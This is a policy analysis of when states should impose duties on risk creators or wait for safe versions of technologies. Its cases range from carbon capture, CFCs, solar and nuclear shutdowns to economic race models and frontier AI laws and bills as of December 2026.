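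The evidence for carbon capture at power plants came from a handful of projects, none of them at a full-size gas plant. The Boundary Dam plant in Saskatchewan has captured carbon dioxide from one coal unit since 2014, though breakdowns have often kept it below its target. Petra Nova in Texas captured about 90% of the carbon dioxide in the exhaust it treated, but it treated only part of the exhaust from one coal unit, and it closed for three years after oil prices fell.

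The Clean Air Task Force (CATF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), two environmental groups, thought this was enough. CATF and NRDC (2025) argued that the EPA had been right in 2024, and that its plan to repeal the rule depended on a new and unlawful test of what counts as demonstrated. They also pointed out that, in the plan, the EPA didn't question whether companies could transport and store the gas. Lutz and Lawrence (2026) reported in *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* that the main association of investor-owned utilities backed repeal of the capture standards.

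The EPA finalized the repeal in September 2026. It found that 90% capture wasn't adequately demonstrated, cost too much, and couldn't be in place by 2032 because the infrastructure was unlikely to be ready. EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that the agency had considered a broader legal argument against regulating these emissions at all, but relied mainly on technical findings, to which judges still tend to defer. Environmental groups sued within hours of publication, and the repeal was due to take effect on November 16. A 2015 rule still requires new coal plants to capture part of their carbon dioxide, but the EPA has proposed to repeal that and every other greenhouse gas limit on power plants.

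The agency therefore reached opposite conclusions about much the same evidence in just over two years. Politics explains some of this, since the two administrations wanted different things from the coal industry. But "adequately demonstrated" also leaves plenty of room for disagreement. The 2024 rule seems to have had strong evidence for capture itself at coal plants, but weaker evidence for its deadline and for gas plants. One project can show that the chemistry works, but it is much weaker evidence that dozens of plants can all find contractors, pipelines and storage sites in the same eight years.

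Few companies will pay for a carbon dioxide pipeline network before a rule creates the demand for it, and the EPA now treats the missing network as a reason not to have the rule. Catalytic converters had a similar problem, because the lead in ordinary gasoline ruined them. The EPA solved it by requiring unleaded gasoline to be generally available by July 1974, before the 1975 models went on sale. It had no comparable power to get the pipelines built.

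### Why a firm may prefer not to invent the safe version

If a regulator can require only what someone has already demonstrated, the first firm to demonstrate a safer design may bring an expensive duty on itself. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year and could develop a cleaner engine for $50 million. The engine would add $200 to the cost of each car, and buyers won't pay extra for cleaner air. If the regulator then requires the engine in every car, the carmaker has spent $50 million to raise its own costs by $200 million a year. It may recover some of this through higher prices, but it would often do better not to develop the engine.

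The economist Dennis Yao (1988) modelled car emission rules as a game between a regulator and an industry that knows its own abilities better than the regulator does. Since the regulator learns from what the industry achieves, the industry has a reason to do less research. The 1972 dispute shows how this incentive can arise. General Motors hadn't put the most effective type of converter on its test cars, so the EPA predicted how they would perform with one, using results mainly from Ford's cars. The EPA was therefore using Ford's progress as evidence against General Motors, and it also used that progress against Ford's own request for more time.

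A technology-forcing standard should remove this problem if firms believe the deadline, because the limit takes effect whether or not anyone has invented a way to meet it. If they expect the regulator to adjust the limit to whatever they have achieved by then, they again have a reason to hold back.

Regulators can reduce the problem by getting evidence from people who would profit from the rule. In 1972 the EPA subpoenaed companies that made converters and similar equipment, which supplied results from 116 of the 500 test vehicles. Foreign competitors also made it harder for American manufacturers to argue that nobody could do better. By 1973 Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazda cars, planned to sell engines that were cleaner than a conventional engine could be even with a converter.

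Steven Puller (2006) showed that an inventor may even want the stricter rule, if the rule raises rivals' costs by more than the inventor's own. In the example above, suppose the engine costs its inventor $200 per car and costs everyone else $300, perhaps because they have to buy a licence. If the rule raises the price of a car by $250, the inventor makes an extra $50 per car and recovers its research costs in a year, as long as its sales hold up. If the price rises by only $150, the inventor loses $50 per car and would have done better to keep quiet about the engine. So the incentive depends heavily on how the firms compete and on whether the inventor can keep its advantage.

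### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

DuPont is the usual example of a firm that came to want regulation. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted regulation but started looking for substitutes. When new rules began to look unlikely around 1980, it sharply cut that research. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

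In 1986, when regulation looked likely again, DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. They later agreed to a complete phase-out, which took effect in richer countries in 1996. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made it harder to undercut those that joined.

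How far DuPont acted out of self-interest is disputed. A ban would replace a cheap product that many companies made with new chemicals that few could make, and DuPont was well placed to sell them. But the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), rejects the popular story that DuPont backed the treaty to sell substitutes it already had ready. DuPont may also have wanted an international treaty because it feared that the United States would otherwise restrict CFCs on its own and leave foreign producers unrestricted. Whatever its motives, DuPont worked seriously on substitutes when it expected regulation and largely stopped when it didn't.

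The treaty has been very successful, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. But a substitute can still pose hazards that people weren't considering when they chose it. Many of the replacement chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well.

### The case against steering toward a substitute

CFC producers had to find something else to sell because governments were banning CFCs. A substitute is a different technology that does the same job without the hazard, and people often hope it can replace the hazardous one without a ban. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, was sceptical of this in his reply to proposals to steer AI development toward a safer kind of system, though most of his evidence comes from outside AI.

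He describes a technology that harms the public but gives whoever uses it a large advantage. Governments could reduce the harm, add safeguards, or restrict the technology. Some people would instead develop a replacement that works on a different principle and avoids the harm but is slightly less competitive. He thinks they overestimate how much control anyone has over the direction of technology, and that the plan attracts support partly because it sounds good. It may also take effort away from measures with a better record. For climate change, he would rather build nuclear power plants, which already work, or cool the planet directly through geoengineering.

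Replacements sometimes succeed, but he attributes this to ordinary market forces. People wanted to save elephants when they developed plastic billiard balls, but plastic replaced ivory because it was far cheaper. He considers solar power the best candidate for a replacement that succeeded through deliberate effort, but he doubts that it qualifies, because it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy and nobody had proved that policy caused its progress.

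One critic replied that governments make products safer and less competitive all the time through safety standards. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that he meant replacing a technology with one built on a different principle, which is a fair distinction. But the critic was also right that much depends on whether a government will accept the cost and whether the substitute exists when the government is ready to act. Another critic said that solar and wind had already made a huge difference to energy production. A third conceded that the strong version of the argument was false but endorsed a weaker one, that the same effort usually achieves more when it goes into safeguards or restrictions.

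CFCs are a problem even for the weaker version, which treats restrictions and substitutes as alternatives. The new refrigerants were more expensive than the old ones and would have failed in an open market. They replaced CFCs because governments banned CFCs, and governments could agree to a ban because industry had become fairly confident that it could find replacements. Some of those replacements worked on quite different principles. Many electronics factories, for example, stopped cleaning circuit boards with CFCs and used water, or changed the soldering so that the boards didn't need cleaning.

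His argument is much stronger when no restriction is coming. A substitute that is even slightly worse for the user then depends on goodwill or subsidies, and a competitor can always go back to the dangerous version.

### How much of solar's success came from policy?

The argument about solar went wrong partly because the two sides used different measures. The critic who saw a huge difference cited a figure of about 40% for renewables in the European Union, but that was a share of electricity only, and it included hydropower. Most of the energy people use reaches them as fuel that they burn in engines, boilers and furnaces, not as electricity.

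Solar panels produced about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the research group Ember, and nearly 9% in the first half of 2025. They supplied between 1% and 3% of the world's total energy in 2024, depending on the method. The lower figure counts only the electricity, while the higher one counts the fuel a power plant would have burned to produce it. In the European Union, renewables supplied nearly half of the electricity in 2024 but only about a quarter of all energy.

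So Gietelink Oldenziel was right about total energy. But a small share can be misleading when it is growing fast, and the world's solar output roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. His claim that wind was not competitive without large subsidies, and probably never would be, was weaker. In 2024, new onshore wind and large solar farms both produced electricity more cheaply, on average, than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plants, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Its figures leave out most of the cost of coping with dark or windless hours, which grows as a country relies more on either source.

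It is harder to measure how much policy contributed to the fall in cost. Solar cells were too expensive for most uses on the ground when engineers first put them on satellites in 1958. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. In 2000 Germany guaranteed the owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the market price of electricity. Demand jumped, and Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories with plenty of state support. *Climate Challenges, Ecological Modernization, and Technological Forcing* (2012) treats guaranteed prices like Germany's as a continuation of the technology forcing that the United States began in the 1970s. The two policies share an aim, but Germany paid people to adopt the clean technology instead of threatening firms that kept the dirty one, as the United States did under the Clean Air Act.

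Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) studied why the cost of solar modules fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. They attributed roughly 60% of the decline to private research, larger factories and production experience, which they thought government policies had encouraged by creating a market. Publicly funded research also contributed. This is good evidence that policy had more than a small effect, though it doesn't settle what would have happened without the policies. Some of the private investment would surely have happened anyway, because solar cells were useful in remote places and their makers could borrow materials and methods from the computer chip industry.

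Solar may also have been unusually easy to support, because factories make panels by the million and each improvement soon spreads to many panels. Governments have also supported nuclear power for decades, but reactors in the United States became more expensive. A government that wants to subsidise a substitute until it can compete should therefore look for one whose cost is likely to fall as production grows. It should also expect to wait, since more than forty years passed between the first solar-powered satellite and the German law.

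Cheap solar power hasn't yet removed the hazard from fossil fuels. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose to another record in 2025 because demand for energy grew faster than the supply of clean energy. By contrast, CFC production collapsed within about a decade of the Montreal Protocol, even though the substitutes cost more, because the treaty made CFCs illegal. Most countries still let power companies burn coal, and many charge them nothing for the carbon dioxide they emit.

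## When each approach is the better choice

A state that waits for a safe version gives up the benefits the dangerous version would have produced in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs those lost benefits.

### A small model of waiting

Suppose a country could start using a technology now, gaining a benefit B each year but facing a yearly chance p of an accident that costs L. If it waits for a safe version, it gives up B each year but avoids that risk. As long as the country could recover from the accident, waiting is better when p × L is greater than B. For example, if B is $1 billion, p is 1% and L is $50 billion, the expected loss is $0.5 billion a year, half the benefit, so the country should start now.

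If the accident would also destroy future benefits worth 1,000, because no second attempt would be possible, the expected loss rises to 10.5 a year (1% × 1,050). The country should then wait, even though the accident is no more likely than before.

Duties on operators could still make it worth starting, but only if they worked very well. If they cut the yearly chance of an accident to 0.05%, the expected loss would be 0.525, and starting would be worthwhile as long as the precautions cost less than 0.475 a year. As with HSE's chemical plant, years without an accident would be weak evidence that the chance was that low.

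Waiting looks much worse if others go ahead. Suppose 20 similar countries each contribute a twentieth of the 1% risk, and an accident in any of them would cause every country a loss of 1,050. A country that waits alone lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.95%. It gives up a benefit of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.525, so it ends up worse off. If all 20 wait, each gives up the same benefit but avoids an expected loss of 10.5. Each country therefore has a reason to go ahead, although they would all be much better off waiting together.

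The model's most serious simplification is that the safe version arrives at the same time whether or not anyone starts using the dangerous one. In practice, engineers often learn to make a technology safer by running it. Suppose the safe version is worth 4 a year, and one year of using the dangerous version would make it arrive three years sooner. Starting would then gain 13, against an expected loss of 10.5.

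The safe version might also never arrive. If the 1,000 consists entirely of the safe version's benefits, and that version has a 4% chance of existing, an accident puts only about 40 at stake. The expected loss falls to 0.9, so the country should start. This doesn't apply if the accident would destroy something people value whether or not the safe version arrives, such as a habitable region.

The choice also depends on whose benefits are counted in the 1,000. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. They will all eventually die without a great medical advance, so Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes a further conclusion,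 that developers should often build the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Someone who also counts future generations would see far more at stake in an accident and would generally wait longer.

### How slowly to adopt a technology that can't be withdrawn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the same trade-off in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. If the technology turns out to be disastrous, some industries won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so society learns by waiting.

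In their example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. The disaster would cost each affected industry one to five times its output, and half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. By their formula, the 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. If output grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology and 2% with the old, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. If the new technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

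In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay loses comparatively little. In industries where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

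Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy in the model is to let industries choose freely where the potential damage is small and to ban the technology elsewhere until a set date. The ban is a kind of safe-version condition for only the most dangerous uses, although it ends because of experience rather than a new design. A single tax on all industries can also slow adoption, but it can't make the most dangerous industries adopt the technology last.

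The result depends heavily on assuming that society learns just as fast when hardly anyone uses the technology. That is plausible for a hazard that researchers can study in a laboratory, but much less plausible for one like the bending fuel rods in EBR-I. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reports that the economist Joshua Gans modelled learning through use and found that it can justify faster adoption, provided that people can reverse the adoption.

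Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator cap how much a firm can expand the technology in each period and revise the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that, even if the firm knows more about the danger than the regulator and cares less about harm to others, the cap gives society at least what it would get if the regulator ran the technology itself with its own information. They also prove that no other policy has a better worst case. The regulator has no reason to abandon the cap later, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance. But the regulator must be able to measure and limit the technology's scale, and the model has only one firm.

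Waiting also achieves little unless somebody uses the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk from a leading AI company without delaying it by more than a year, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake it. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company develops at full speed for 18 months. To meet the cap, the company would have to spend about 17 of the 30 available months on safety research alone. If that research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can satisfy both limits.

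When safety research is productive enough for the company to do the safety work first and then develop at its usual pace, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% or lower. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The inputs come from forecasters' judgments, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but a regulator that imposes a delay needs some reason to think the research will succeed.

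### Approval, withdrawal and liability

If people can withdraw a technology after it goes wrong, the case for waiting is weaker, and the state has to decide which duties to impose. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares three tools: approval before launch, withdrawal orders after launch, and strict liability. In its model, a firm pays for tests before launch, and everyone keeps learning about the product once it is on the market. The firm earns the same whether the product is good or bad for society, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw the product.

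The best mix of liability and regulation depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If it doesn't benefit them at all, making the firm pay for all the harm is enough. If the benefit to others is small, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal standards at the socially ideal level, and add liability because the firm would otherwise put too much effort into testing doubtful products. If the benefit is large, liability would discourage useful research, so the regulator should drop it and make both standards more lenient than the ideal. Henry and colleagues think this helps explain why several governments protected makers of COVID-19 vaccines from lawsuits.

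Drugs take about 12 years to go from early testing to American approval, while regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. One suggested explanation is that aircraft safety relies more on liability. But two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before regulators around the world grounded the plane. Withdrawal and liability did eventually take effect, and although the loss of life was terrible, the rest of the industry could survive and learn from it. Relying on withdrawal and liability doesn't help with a product that does all its damage before anyone can withdraw it.

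Liability also works badly when a developer sincerely disagrees with the regulator about the danger. Suppose a product would earn $5 million and might cause $1 billion of harm. A regulator that puts the chance of harm at 1% expects $10 million of harm and would want to block the product. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1% expects to pay only $1 million in damages, so it releases the product even under full liability.

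The conclusion of the best-known economic model of this problem has changed. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was sufficient alone, but that testing combined with liability came close to the ideal when tests were cheap. In their 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues give more weight to disagreement and find that testing combined with approval achieves the ideal outcome. The regulator lets the developer release a risky product to a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release. This works whatever the developer believes, and even if the developer couldn't pay for all the harm.

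The newer result assumes that society should use the regulator's view of the risk, which the developer would dispute. The model also treats irreversible release very crudely. When release is irreversible, the regulator allows a product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, and bans it otherwise. The model gets this rule by giving the later period no weight, which removes the main reason to wait for better evidence.

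### When rivals won't wait

None of these models includes a rival that responds to what the regulator does. Standard investment theory holds that waiting becomes more valuable as the harm from a mistake grows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this fails in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A catastrophe would hurt both competitors whoever caused it, so neither avoids the harm by holding back, and each fears that the other will build AGI first. The 20 countries in the small model are in a similar position.

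In a race, making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two countries competing to be first to use a powerful technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker version it already understands fairly well, or use its most powerful version. The most powerful version gives a country the best chance of winning, but also carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both.

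In one example with fairly mild rivalry, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that a country causes a disaster each time it uses its most powerful version of a technology. Above about 20%, neither country uses that version before it has fully mastered the technology. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it early only if they are level. Below about 17%, both use it early whatever their position. So if researchers reduce the danger from just over 20% to just under 17%, the countries become so much more willing to take the risk that a disaster is more likely overall. Further reductions eventually make the race safer.

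This is one of the better arguments for demanding a safe version and not just a safer one. It is weaker when rivals are very hostile, because they may already be using their most dangerous version, in which case any improvement helps. The thresholds also rest on illustrative numbers, and Stafford and colleagues consider only the least risky way the two countries could settle into the race. Reducing hostility never raises the risk in their model, which makes it a safer policy than a partial technical fix.

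They also find that the most dangerous competitor can be one that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning if it cuts corners. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) behaved similarly. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and people also reacted to their opponent's last move. A simple game can't show how a government or a large company would behave, but it suggests that a rule leaving one competitor just behind another could make the trailing competitor more reckless.

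Recent models of competing firms reach similar conclusions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms advancing a technology that may cause a disaster for all of them. According to the summary of its results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and agreeing on a slower pace is harder when they can hide their capabilities. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market is large enough, firms race to build AGI even though building it has a negative expected value. Mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves can help in some circumstances.

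### What people use while they wait

Waiting is safe in the small model, but in practice people who can't use one technology generally use another. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that stopping development isn't safe if any risky technology already exists. Further development may produce remedies for it, or make society rich enough to pay for more safety. The paper finds that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

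Electricity is the best-studied example. Hannah Ritchie, of the research group Our World in Data, has compared how many people accidents and air pollution kill per terawatt-hour of electricity. A large nuclear reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
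| Solar | 0.02 |

If a state keeps one large reactor idle and burns coal instead, about 170 more people die each year at these rates. The increase is about 20 with gas and practically zero with wind or solar. The same safety rule can therefore lead to many deaths in one country and hardly any in another, depending on what replaces nuclear power.

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl vary widely, with some critics of nuclear power putting them as high as 60,000. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even that estimate would add only 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, which leaves nuclear power well below gas. The fossil fuel figures come mainly from European plants around the turn of the century. They are probably too high for a modern plant with good filters and too low for a dirty one near a large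 city, and they leave out climate change. The table also can't include future harm, such as a leak from buried waste in 10,000 years.

### The German and Japanese shutdowns

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and the last three in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. An early version estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The published version puts the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths.

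By a rough calculation, the expected harm from accidents at the eight reactors was far below the estimated harm from shutting them down, in both deaths and money. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had suffered two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have about a 0.11% chance of such an accident each year. If each accident eventually killed 16,000 people, a fairly high estimate for Chernobyl, the expected toll would be about 18 deaths a year. If each caused $190 billion in damage, as Fukushima did, the expected cost would be about $210 million a year.

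The study has weaknesses. It assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Supporters of the phase-out reply that closing reactors and expanding renewable energy were part of the same political bargain. Coal power in Germany also fell over the decade, so the phase-out mainly slowed the decline. The study estimates deaths using models of how pollution spreads and affects health, because doctors can't identify which patients died from a particular plant's smoke. Power plants across the European Union also share a limit on carbon emissions, so some of Germany's extra carbon dioxide may have meant lower emissions elsewhere. This offset doesn't apply to the local pollution that causes most of the deaths.

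Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012 and replaced their output mostly with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) compared deaths in cold weather across 21 cities. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 because people cut back on heating. Those cities contained 28% of Japan's population, so the national total could be about 4,500. They concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the Fukushima accident itself.

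Because the accident had already happened, the decision to restart the remaining reactors should have depended on how many people they would probably kill in future, rather than on that comparison. That number was uncertain in 2011, because the accident had just shown that Japan's regulators had underestimated the danger from tsunamis. Fuel prices and a weaker yen also affected electricity bills, and the government was urging people to save power. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that this campaign increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from prices and how much from official advice.

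Both countries closed reactors that were already running, but a safe-version condition usually applies to new ones. Closing a plant suddenly leaves little time to build a cleaner replacement. A state that refuses permission for a new reactor years in advance has time to plan a better alternative, although it may still choose coal.

Two American shutdowns show how much depends on what replaces a nuclear plant. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, shut two nuclear plants in 1985 over safety concerns. Edson Severnini (2017) found that its coal plants made up nearly all the lost electricity, and that babies in the most polluted areas were probably born lighter as a result. When equipment problems closed California's San Onofre plant in 2012, gas plants replaced most of its output. Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman (2016) estimated that this raised the cost of generating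 electricity by about $350 million in the first year. San Onofre had produced about 16 terawatt-hours a year, so at the rates in the table, the switch to gas would cause about 45 deaths a year, compared with nearly 400 for a switch to coal.

Strict regulation of one risk creator can shift activity to a worse one. In Germany and Tennessee, the main reason was that coal plants didn't have to pay for most of the deaths they caused. If the plants had paid for those deaths, gas or renewable energy would have replaced more of the nuclear power. The solution may therefore be stricter duties on coal as much as more lenient rules on reactors.

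Similar shifts can happen within one industry. In a Fast Company Middle East article, a researcher who worked on a recent model of AI regulation describes a developer of general-purpose AI and a company that adapts it for customers. Weak safety rules that cover only the second company can backfire, since each company chooses how much to invest in safety and may respond to limits on the other.

### Conditions that favour each approach

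| | Favours duties on everyone who creates the risk | Favours a safe-version condition |
|---|---|---|
| The worst plausible accident | Society could recover and learn from it | Irreversible harm |
| Knowledge of the risk | Enough experience to estimate it and check that precautions work | Estimates so uncertain that nobody can show the risk is low |
| What people would use meanwhile | Something more harmful | Something no worse, or nothing they badly need |
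| How engineers will find the safe version | Mainly by running the technology | Research that doesn't need the dangerous version |
| Who the rule can reach | Only some of those who create the risk | Nearly all of them |

The most important consideration is whether the harm would be irreversible, because irreversible harm can outweigh a large yearly benefit even when an accident is unlikely. But irreversibility alone doesn't justify waiting for a safe version. In the small model, waiting fails if almost everyone else goes ahead, and it may fail if nobody is likely to develop the safe version. Where duties are the better choice, a state can use Shavell's factors to choose between regulation and liability.

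The genetic engineering rules of the 1970s met most of the conditions for waiting. The hazard was unknown and possibly irreversible, biologists could develop the weakened strain without running the dangerous experiments, and the short delay didn't push anyone towards something worse. The rules' main weakness was that they bound only scientists with NIH funding.

Nuclear waste is a harder case because buried waste could do irreversible harm, but operators can store spent fuel above ground for decades first. That makes it reasonable to license a reactor and require its owner to develop and pay for disposal, as Sweden eventually did. The case for licensing is stronger if the alternative is coal than if the country could build wind and solar power instead. Refusing a license makes more sense if the state doubts that the owner, or any future government, will do the work.

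When the harm would be irreversible but a rule can't reach everyone, a state may still have a reason to wait if it can influence others. In the small model of 20 countries, a country that waits alone gives up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.525. If its example persuades one other country to wait, the expected loss it avoids rises to 1.05, and waiting becomes worthwhile.

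## AI rules that apply to every developer

One possible goal for AI safety is for every developer that creates a serious risk to meet a standard. Developers could keep working without anyone first building a perfectly safe system, as long as each controlled the risks of its own models, much as offshore operators do for their platforms. The standard would apply to more than the leading company, because a careless company a few months behind could cause the same disaster.

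The main argument for rules that apply to every developer is that safety takes time and money, so a company that takes more care than its rivals may fall behind them. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called this a collective action problem in October 2026 and said it made voluntary self-regulation hard to sustain. A rule that binds everyone removes much of the disadvantage of being careful. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump in September, but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

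Applying AI rules to every developer requires a regulator that can identify the developers, write a standard for them, check whether they meet it, and enforce it against all of them. Identifying them is probably the easiest of these tasks at the moment.

### Finding the developers

Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so few companies can do it, and those companies are hard to hide. California, New York and Illinois therefore define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed this threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

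But computation is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, a developer could match a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ operations by using 3 × 10²⁶ a year later and 10²⁶ the year after that. The last of these models would fall outside the law. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now before Congress, seems not to allow this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a power to raise the bill's thresholds but not to lower them.

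The bill also puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. This protects small firms, but a well-funded company that sold nothing and used its model only for its own research would escape those duties, however dangerous the model was. A test based on what a model can do would be fairer, but someone would have to examine the model to find out whether the law applied to it.

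### The laws and bills as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that this risk comes from the model's underlying abilities and not from a particular use, such as screening job applicants. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer doesn't need approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

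The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Under a voluntary code of practice, each company is expected to decide in advance how much systemic risk it would accept, and to hold back any model that exceeds that amount.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold.

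New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, mostly follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. An earlier version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that standard out of the final law. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added annual outside audits.

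A published plan may matter more than the fines suggest, because a victim's lawyer can compare it with what the company did. American courts can also find a whole industry's usual practices negligent. In 1932 a court held that tugboats should have carried working radio receivers, although most tugs did not. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary AI standards can acquire legal force through negligence law. California may also move beyond disclosure. In November it unveiled recommendations for safety standards and continuing oversight, Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

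Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June, Trump ordered agencies to set up voluntary testing, and the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). But that same month, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. LawAI, a legal think tank, considers it a serious problem for the government to use older powers that weren't designed for AI and give the company no due process.

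*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give federal power a firmer basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. Large developers would publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits, and the very largest would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions were adequate. In the July version, the verifier's benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but failing it wouldn't automatically stop a release. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would last 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and the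 Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

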